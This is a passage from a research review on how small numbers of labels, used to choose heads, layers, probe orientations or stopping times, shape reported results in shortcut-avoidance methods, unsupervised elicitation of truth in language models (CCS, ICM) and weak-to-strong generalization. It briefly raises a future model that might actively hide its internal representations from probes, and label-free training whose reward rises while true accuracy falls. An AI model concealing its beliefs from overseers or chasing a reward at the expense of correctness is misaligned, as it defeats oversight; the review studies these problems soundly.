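A better test is to apply the same selection step to ordinary models. On Waterbirds, an average of two independently trained models scored 34.8 per cent, and using target labels to choose between them gave 36.0. The labels helped little because both models had learned much the same thing. They probably helped DivDis a great deal. If its rejected head was about as bad as the ordinary models, which scored between 7 and 36 per cent, selection added between 23 and 38 points.

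Lee, Yao and Finn also compared DivDis with two methods that train on target labels. One added the labelled images to the training data, and the other retrained only the network's last layer. DivDis did better with four labels than either method did with 128, but it had the advantage of a large unlabelled target set, which the other two did not use.

The gains were smaller on medical data with natural differences between source and target. DivDis was 90.4 per cent accurate at detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best competing method. On chest X-rays, ordinary models tend to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, from 0.717 to 0.737.

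### What produces a good candidate

Selection can only pick from the heads that training has produced. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) therefore used oracle selection to study when training produces a good head. They studied DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that trains its models one after another and pushes each new one to disagree with the earlier ones on every unlabelled example.

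DivDis and D-BAT need different unlabelled data. If bird and background match in half of the unlabelled images, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background agree half the time, which the DivDis loss rewards. If bird and background never match, the two classifiers always disagree, which D-BAT rewards and DivDis penalises. In experiments on images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix of matching and mismatched images moved away from the one that best suited the method. Changing the number of heads or the weight on disagreement did not make up for the drop. If shortcut and label matched in every unlabelled image, neither method could beat chance.

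The network and its pretraining also affected accuracy. On Waterbirds and OfficeHome, the second-best choice of network and pretraining was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No choice was best on both, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would work. With D-BAT, changing only the unlabelled data could change which of two networks was more accurate. A simple network reached 89.2 per cent with one unlabelled set and 55.4 with another, while a ResNet18, a standard image network, reached 56.7 and 77.0. A user who chose the most accurate of several networks would need labels for that choice too, beyond the 16 for choosing a head.

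Adding more heads did not help. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT stayed at 57.1 per cent whether it had two models or five, and DivDis stayed between 48 and 52. Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees little. For $n$ target examples with two classes, there can be $2n-1$ labellings that are each right on at most half of the examples, even though any two of them agree on at most half. Two heads can be enough in practice only because networks and their pretraining are biased towards some features over others.

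Later work by the lead author of DivDis replaces the choice of one head with a weighted average of many. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, apply this to reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Their method, HyRe, trains a network with, for instance, 100 heads and gives head $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-L_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-L_j)}$$

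where $L_k$ can simply be the number of mistakes the head makes on the labelled examples. A head with no mistakes then gets 7.4 times the weight of a head with two. With as few as five labelled pairs of answers for each target, HyRe beat the leading reward models with 2 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a standard test. Across 32 tasks of matching particular users' preferences, it improved accuracy by 20 per cent.

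Here too, the heads limit how much the labels can help. Reweighting the heads raised accuracy at judging which answers are harmless from 50.9 to 57.7 per cent, while a model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3 per cent. In a smaller artificial experiment, HyRe did better than fine-tuning when there were few labels but fell behind as more were added.

### Group labels kept for validation

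DivDis uses its labels to choose between features. Other methods for avoiding shortcuts train on ordinary class labels but need *group labels*, which record the shortcut feature as well as the class, to choose hyperparameters. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) states this requirement in its abstract.

JTT first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the training set with those examples repeated many times. The misclassified examples tend to be ones where the shortcut fails. In Waterbirds, water birds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images but 19 per cent of the misclassified ones. The user has to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the misclassified examples, along with the usual hyperparameters.

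Liu and colleagues tuned JTT and two similar methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent. It includes DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn tuned in the same two ways:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
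|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| DivDis | 81.0 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

Tuning with group labels raised JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. An ordinary model tuned the same way reached 72.6 and 47.2 per cent, more than JTT reached without group labels. When both used the labels, JTT was still 14 and 34 points ahead of the ordinary model.

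Average accuracy is a poor guide because the groups a model does worst on can be tiny. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, blond men make up 0.9 per cent of the training images. A model tested on data with the same mix could misclassify every blond man and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker measures against over-fitting.

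The validation set could be fairly small. On Waterbirds, JTT kept its accuracy with 119 group-labelled images but dropped to 76.0 per cent with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images, a twentieth of the original set, were enough. These counts understate the information supplied, however, because someone must already know what the shortcut is before the groups can be labelled.

Without group labels for tuning, DivDis came close to its best Waterbirds result, although it still used 16 target labels to choose a head. On CelebA it was far behind JTT tuned with group labels. Similarly, the method in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) beat earlier ones when tuned for average accuracy, but did better still when tuned with group labels. According to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), methods that train without group labels are more sensitive to hyperparameters, so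 they depend more on the labels used to tune them.

More recent methods try to find the groups automatically. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty to detect shortcuts. The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) finds groups without labels. It roughly matched methods tuned with group labels on three benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and trailed them on a fourth. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels, so its comparison does not test how well those methods perform without them.

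### When a few labels were enough

In the successful cases, the candidates were few and differed greatly, at least one was good, and the labels came from the data that mattered.

The benefit of having few candidates is clearest when the selection score is noisy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several ways of correcting for shortcuts. RR-ClArC required a large search over settings, and unreliable selection hurt its results. Validation scores were equally noisy for Group DRO and last-layer retraining, but the noise hurt their results less because they had few settings to choose among.

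The user needs fewer labels when the candidates differ greatly, especially if the labelled examples are ones on which the candidates disagree. When Lee, Yao and Finn combined digits with photographs of cars and trucks, one label chosen this way was enough to identify the better head, while random labelling took about 32.

The differences must also be large compared with the noise in the score. Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on a few examples from one small group. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends tuning by overall loss when validation data are scarce, even if the goal is to do well on the worst group. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, with many groups, choosing models by their average accuracy on the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy on test data than choosing by the single worst group.

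DivDis did not always produce a good candidate. Lee, Yao and Finn built images from four small pictures, any of which could predict the training label, and trained four heads. The best head for the digits was 99.4 per cent accurate, but the best head for the hardest picture, a small photograph, was only 53.4 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the user had wanted to classify by the photograph, no number of selection labels could have found an accurate head among the four.

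The fourth condition rules out using source labels to choose between DivDis heads by accuracy, because training makes all the heads fit those labels. Labels for the wrong groups can be just as uninformative. On the Follicles dataset, the 2026 reproducibility study replaced the group labels with labels from an automatic tool, SpRAy, which may have detected a different shortcut. Choosing models by their accuracy on those groups worked about as well as choosing at random.

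A user can check the first two conditions without labels, by counting the candidates and measuring how often they disagree on target data. Checking the third requires labels, but those used for selection already provide some evidence. If two heads disagree on 16 yes-or-no questions and each is right on about eight, probably neither has learned what the user wants. The fourth condition is harder to check, because the user has to know which cases matter before choosing what to label.

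## Labels used to choose in experiments on truth in language models

Several methods are designed to get true answers from a language model without training it on labelled answers. Researchers want such methods for questions that people cannot answer, where nobody could supply selection labels. But they need questions with known answers to test the methods, and in several experiments they also used those answers to choose a layer, a stopping time or which side of a split means "true".

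### How CCS works

Burns and colleagues built contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other features of a model's activations to follow this rule. The method has five steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a *contrast pair*.
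2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last word, which gives two lists of numbers.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the easiest difference to find within a pair would be the last word.
4. Train a probe that turns each normalised list into a probability that the text is true. Repeat this from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.
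5. For a new question, average the probability for the "Yes" text and one minus the probability for the "No" text. Averages above 0.5 fall on one side of the split and those below 0.5 on the other.

The probe computes $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the normalised list, $\theta$ and $b$ are the parameters, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text, the loss for one question is

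$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, for confidence, is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
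| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained on the consistency term alone could output 0.5 every time, and one trained on the confidence term alone could label both texts false. Training on the sum of the two terms rules out both outcomes. But the sum is the same for the first two rows, so training cannot distinguish an accurate probe from its exact reverse.

### Choosing the side that means "true"

Burns and colleagues scored the predictions for each test set both as given and with every answer flipped, and reported the higher accuracy. Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent, a selection gain of 21.2 points over choosing the orientation at random. Asking the models directly, with a correction that made half of the answers "yes", gave 67.2 per cent. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7 per cent. The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because it had already been trained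 on nine of the datasets.

Under this scoring rule, no CCS result could fall below 50 per cent. Chance inflates the scores only slightly, since a useless probe would score about 52 per cent on a typical test set of 400 questions. The rule can inflate scores more if the orientation changes between datasets. A probe that is 75 per cent accurate on one dataset and 25 per cent accurate on another would average 50 per cent for a user who had fixed the orientation beforehand, but the rule gives it 75 per cent on both.

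The researchers also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, and accuracy was often about as high as when they trained and tested on the same dataset. If they oriented each of these test sets in the same way, as their description suggests, the result shows that the split carries over between tasks, but not that its orientation does.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, criticised the scoring in a review posted below Collin Burns's essay *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*. Unlike the methods it is compared with, CCS fits one binary parameter on the test set and so cannot do worse than chance. Chan thought this weakened the paper's repeated claims to use no labels, and wished the paper had discussed it in more than one sentence.

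The review does not report how many points of accuracy the choice added. Chan had run no code and relied on collaborators' reports and on another researcher's tests of random directions scored in the same way. From these, Chan concluded that a fairer baseline would lower the headline numbers significantly but that the results would broadly hold up. Chan hoped someone would check how much accuracy would fall if the orientation were chosen using the training data.

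In an appendix, Burns and colleagues sketch a way to tell which side of a probe's split is true without using labels, though they did not try it in their experiments. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" on side A and "Paris is in Spain" on side B. If the split is right, one statement is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The side where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false side. This works only if the language model represents the truth of compound statements and the probe remains accurate on them.

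A user could instead label a few easy questions to learn which side of the split contains the true answers. About nine labels are enough if the split is reasonably accurate. This assumes that the same side contains the true answers to the hard questions.

### Layers and prompts

Burns and colleagues made most of their other choices without labels. They used the last layer by default, although middle layers gave higher accuracy on two models. Three models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The researchers generally used whichever part gave the lower CCS loss.

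The choice between encoder and decoder mattered when they put absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. When they asked one model, UnifiedQA, directly, its accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent on the encoder but fell from 81.0 to 73.5 on the decoder. The loss, which is computed without labels, had indicated the encoder, so it was a good guide in this case.

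"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports main results averaged over 8 to 13 prompts per dataset, not results from the best prompt. However, the researchers used labels to choose a prompt when testing how few contrast pairs CCS needs. For each model and dataset, they trained CCS on the prompt that gave the highest accuracy when they asked the model directly, then tested it on all the prompts. CCS sometimes did well with a single pair, but without a comparison with a randomly chosen prompt, it is unclear how much the choice of prompt contributed.

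### When another feature is easier to find

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other methods on data in which some feature other than truth stands out. They used labels to choose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also used labels to orient each unsupervised probe in the direction with the higher AUROC.

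AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so choosing the better direction with labels again meant that no probe could fall below chance. The team also tested randomly drawn probes and chose their directions in the same way. Comparing them with CCS is fair because both get the same help from the labels.

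In the first test, the task was to identify which of two solutions to a GSM8K question was correct. The team then added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

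Choosing an orientation cannot improve a probe that follows the professor's opinion, because the probe and its reverse are each right half the time.

LIAR, a collection of political statements, has unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method found leaning when Canavan and colleagues prompted for it, but when they prompted for correctness, nearly every method still gave answers that matched leaning better than correctness. Similarly, on Civil Comments, the collection of online comments, prompts about sexual explicitness produced answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, for every method except bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next.

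Bootstrapped prompting has weaknesses too. Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, reports that the method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The layer choice is easier to defend for LIAR and Civil Comments than for the modified GSM8K problems. For LIAR and Civil Comments, the labels used to choose the layer came from a different task, which a real user could arrange, but for GSM8K they came from almost the same task. The choice also favoured CCS over the other probes, since the team picked the layer by CCS's performance.

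Labels can also help before training starts. Burns and colleagues balanced the two answers in every dataset, which requires knowing the answers. To see how much this matters, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data. Compared with training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, CCS did about as well or better with only incorrect solutions, and significantly worse with only correct ones. A user who cannot check the answers would not know how balanced the data are.

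### Weighting many probes with easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried a form of selection that a user could carry out, with labels from questions that anyone can answer. They took 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the main directions in which the contrast pairs vary (their principal components). They measured the AUROC of each probe, $A_k$, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and gave it the weight

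$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left((A_k - 0.5)/0.1\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((A_j - 0.5)/0.1\right)}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy statements then gets 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. HyRe, which reweights the heads of a network, works similarly but uses labels from the target task.

For comparison, the team weighted the probes without labels. They added the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise.

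The ensembles of principal components were the only methods that followed correctness instead of political leaning on LIAR. They did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments, and no ensemble was reliable across all the tests. Combining the CCS loss with ordinary training on the easy statements was also unreliable. Labels on easy statements can help choose a probe for the right feature only if the pool contains one and the probes that do well on easy statements also do well on hard ones.

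### Internal coherence maximisation

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a labelled set $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the language model gives to the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ when the prompt contains all the other labelled examples. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both labelled as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

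The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the result if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the result with probability $\exp(-\Delta/T)$. The "temperature" $T$ drops during the search, so changes that lower $U$ become less likely to be kept. The same model is then fine-tuned on the final labels.

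The table shows accuracy in per cent on judging solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca):

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on people's or correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

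The last column uses correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For Alpaca it uses one person's judgement per example, while the test labels are the majority view of four people. On a fourth task, telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, ICM scored 79.7 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent using correct labels and 60 per cent for people.

ICM outperformed CCS even though Wen and colleagues used labels to choose the best layer and orientation for CCS on each task. They set ICM's $\alpha$ without validation data, starting at 50 and lowering it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels. ICM also needs no separate choice of orientation, apparently because the words "True" and "False" in the prompt already mean something to the model. ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

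*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a January 2026 re-examination of ICM by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that true labels did enter the TruthfulQA experiment in another way, through the consistency rule. The rule required two responses to the same question to get the same label if their true labels matched, and different labels if they did not. Six responses to one question have 64 possible labellings, and only two satisfy this rule. The true labels therefore supply five of the six bits, and if the model recognises one response as plainly false, the rule determines the labels of the other five.

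Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak probably accounts for a limited part of the 90.9 per cent. The rules for the other tasks do not require true labels. One such rule is that reply A cannot be better than reply B while B is better than A.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task they designed to be impossible. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt only said to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model or the prompt indicated this preference.

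### What a prompt supplies without true labels

Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could match. Their simplest method put a few example questions in the prompt, half labelled true and half false at random. To measure the result, they compared it with the accuracy from prompts without examples and from prompts with many correctly labelled ones:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{no examples}}}{A_{\text{correct labels}} - A_{\text{no examples}}}$$

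Random labels recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap on the three main tasks. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to roughly 61 per cent, while 16 correctly labelled examples reached about 68 per cent. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a point of the result with correct labels.

Random labels carry no information about which answers are true, so the improvement must come from the rest of the prompt, where the examples show what kind of question to expect and how to word the answer. Small formatting details can also matter. The prompts in the original ICM experiments ended with a stray space, and removing it improved accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had randomly labelled ones.

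Unlike selection labels, a prompt changes the model's answers. It can therefore improve every candidate at once, and counting deciding bits does not measure its effect. Prompting and selection overlap only when a researcher writes several prompts and uses labels to keep the most accurate one.

Contrast pairs are a similar case. Burns and colleagues tried two simpler ways of splitting the same pairs into groups, which averaged 70.1 and 70.2 per cent accuracy, close to the 71.2 per cent of CCS. Chan concluded that most of the performance came from the pairs, not the consistency loss. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of their work, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM also needs human input, such as a written description of the task.

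A method that starts from a prompt without examples can therefore appear to draw out hidden knowledge when it has mainly clarified the task. The random-label prompt is a better baseline, although it doesn't always score higher. On the blog posts, it did worse than a prompt without examples, while one round of bootstrapping was enough to match the performance of correct labels.

The strongest simple method combined bootstrapping with the consistency rules and recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. For TruthfulQA, Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule based on true labels to compare their results with the earlier ones, so the TruthfulQA result has the same leak.

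These figures are for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50 to 55 per cent. The researchers think that larger training runs teach the model something new instead of only drawing out what it can already do.

### Stopping against the true answers

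Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to repeat the ICM experiments, using settings the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They decided not to report the peak, because someone without labels could not have known when to stop.

Burns and others had measured the value of such a choice in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

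$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

The student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on true labels. When the student and the weak model differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training, because it began to reproduce the weak model's mistakes. The decline could begin well before the student had gone through the training data once.

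The researchers then looked at what would happen if they stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on the true test labels:

| Task | Compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | End of training | About 5 points |
| 22 language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| 22 language tasks | Stopping by accuracy on weak labels | 10 points |

These gains are in percentage points of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the ceiling. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a gain of 15 points in PGR is a gain of 3 points in accuracy. The gains may also be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

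*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes this kind of stopping as cheating rather than a valid method, and presents the result as evidence that students overfit to weak labels. The researchers also tried adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict the weak labels. With this term, the advantage of stopping based on true labels instead of weak ones fell from 15 points to about 5 on the language tasks with large differences between the models.

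They also disclosed that they checked results against the true answers many times while developing their methods, a use of labels that is harder to count. As a precaution, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

Later theory gives some support to early stopping. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in one setting with abundant data, stopping at a certain time gives a student that fits all the correctly labelled training examples and outperforms its supervisor, though someone without true labels still has to find that time.

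### Reinforcement learning without correct answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that receive high rewards. For mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. Label-free versions calculate the reward from the model's own output instead. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes two. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. Intuitor rewards the model for being confident about each next word.

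Suppose a model answers "12" to a problem 60 per cent of the time and "15" otherwise. TTRL will push it towards always answering "12". If "12" is correct, accuracy rises from 60 to 100 per cent, and if "15" is correct, accuracy falls from 40 per cent to zero. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all rewards of this type sharpen preferences the model already has. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method, and only the timing differed.

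The reward cannot be used to decide when to stop training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how the reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls, until in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. Domain adaptation has the same difficulty when the training loss is also used to select the model.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, used labels to get around this. All their label-free methods eventually collapsed, so they stopped each run at its highest validation accuracy, which requires correct answers, and tested that checkpoint. They counted a run as a failure only if it never improved on the original model. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six sets of mathematics problems, for a reward based on correct answers and for their best label-free reward:

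| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9 | 26.4 | Collapsed |

Zhang and colleagues disclose the stopping rule but do not report accuracy at a fixed or random stopping time, so how much the rule raised accuracy is unknown. The gain could easily exceed the half-point lead over correct answers on Qwen3-8B. The choice of stopping time mattered most for the DeepSeek model, which improved only briefly before collapsing.

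The large gains on the Qwen models also have a possible explanation that involves no knowledge of mathematics. The best label-free reward depended only on the length of the answer. The researchers suspect that it helped because answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and shorter ones were less likely to be cut off. If so, the models mainly learned from the reward to fit the format of the test, much as they do from examples with random labels in a prompt.

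Some label-free training may not need a carefully chosen stopping time. He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, still base the reward on agreement between answers, but use it to adjust only the reasoning, not the words of the final answer. They report stable training on three models, with results that match those of training with correct answers. If a method stays stable, a user could fix the length of training in advance and need no labels to choose a checkpoint.

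### How many bits the labels could supply

The number of candidates, where known, gives an upper limit. Llama 3.1 has 32 layers in the 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

| Experiment | What the true labels decided | Limit in bits | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, main results | Orientation | 1 per test set, or 1 per prompt if chosen separately | 21.2 points over a random orientation |
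| Burns and colleagues, few contrast pairs | Training prompt | 3.7 per model and dataset | None measured |
| Canavan and colleagues, competing features | Layer | 5 in total | None measured |
| Canavan and colleagues, competing features | Orientation | 1 per probe and test | None measured |
| Canavan and colleagues, ensembles | Weights of 128 or 256 probes | No simple limit; 7 or 8 to name one probe | No reliable gain |
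| Wen and colleagues, CCS as a rival | Layer and orientation | 6 or 7.3 per task | None measured |
| Wen and colleagues, ICM on TruthfulQA | Which responses share a label | $m - 1$ for a question with $m$ responses | Moderate, from removing the rule |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, random labels | Nothing | 0 | None from true labels; 53 to 93 per cent of the gap recovered |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Stopping time | $\log_2$ of the number of checks | 5 to 15 points of PGR |
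| Zhang and colleagues | Stopping time | $\log_2$ of the number of checks | None measured |

Using labels to choose which of a hundred checkpoints to stop training at would add at most 6.6 bits of information. In practice the labels would add less, because neighbouring checkpoints usually give similar answers.

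## Would a few bits identify what a model believes?

In December 2022, Collin Burns outlined how a method like CCS might find what a future language model believes, leaving only a few bits to decide at the end. *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* is about GPT-n, a model that knows more than people do. People could not check many of its answers, so training it on their judgements might teach it to repeat their mistakes. Burns proposes looking for the model's beliefs in its activations instead.

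### The four hypotheses

Burns calls a feature of the activations *truth-like* if it follows the logic of truth, for instance by giving a statement and its negation opposite values. A feature that records what people would say can do this too, so CCS might find that one instead of the model's belief. Burns's case for telling them apart rests on four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It helps a model predict text to represent whether a statement is true and whether people think so. It rarely helps to represent whether Bill Gates in particular thinks so, unless the prompt asks.
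2. Researchers can find all of these features. They could find one with a method like CCS, then search for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One of the features is whether the statement is actually true, which Burns treats as the model's belief.
4. Researchers can specify the remaining bits without supervision.

Burns usually imagines 1 to 3 bits remaining after the third step, or two to eight candidates. Even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. Reaching this stage may be "almost the full problem".

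Burns offers all this as a rough sketch, expects some of the hypotheses to be wrong, and assumes that the model does not actively hide its representations. Burns also writes that the CCS experiments do not show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense. Experiments on current models therefore test the argument only indirectly.

### What a few bits cost and what they decide

The remark about 10 bits fits the theory of selection, since the number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. About 880 labels would be enough to measure each of a million candidates (20 bits) to within ten points. Choosing an orientation would take even fewer labels.

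A few bits can decide most of the result, as orientation did in the main CCS experiments. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, drew directions at random, did no training, and used the test labels to orient them. On some easy datasets these directions averaged 75 per cent accuracy, so the one bit that set the orientation added 25 points without any learning. Burns replied that CCS still did much better, because an increase from 75 to 95 per cent removes four-fifths of the errors.

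The same applies to the choice between "what people would say" and "what the model believes". If the two features agree on 95 per cent of questions, choosing the wrong one changes only 5 per cent of the answers. But that 5 per cent includes every question on which the model is right and people are wrong, and those are the questions for which anyone would want the method. Whether Burns's stage is almost the full problem therefore depends on whether someone can supply the last bit.

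### Is the list short?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that it is not. They begin with a proof about the CCS loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if not. Now define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

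The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although it has nothing to do with truth. Every other way of assigning ones and zeros to the questions also has zero loss, so the loss alone leaves one bit per question undecided, as with the pool of all possible labellings of a hundred drawings.

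A second theorem shows that replacing any probe's $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts of any chosen questions leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term treats "both true" and "both false" alike (the original does not). In principle, then, the loss leaves orientation undecided for each question separately, not just once for the whole dataset.

These proofs allow any function of the question, but a CCS probe must be a simple function of the model's activations, which rules out most of these labellings. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove that a CCS probe could express such a function or that training would find it. The feature CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and they see no argument that any of these must favour knowledge.

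Their experiments show that unsupervised methods can pick out other features in practice. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent for every unsupervised method. Two simple clustering methods sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS runs. In a more natural version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted that opinion. The team add that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

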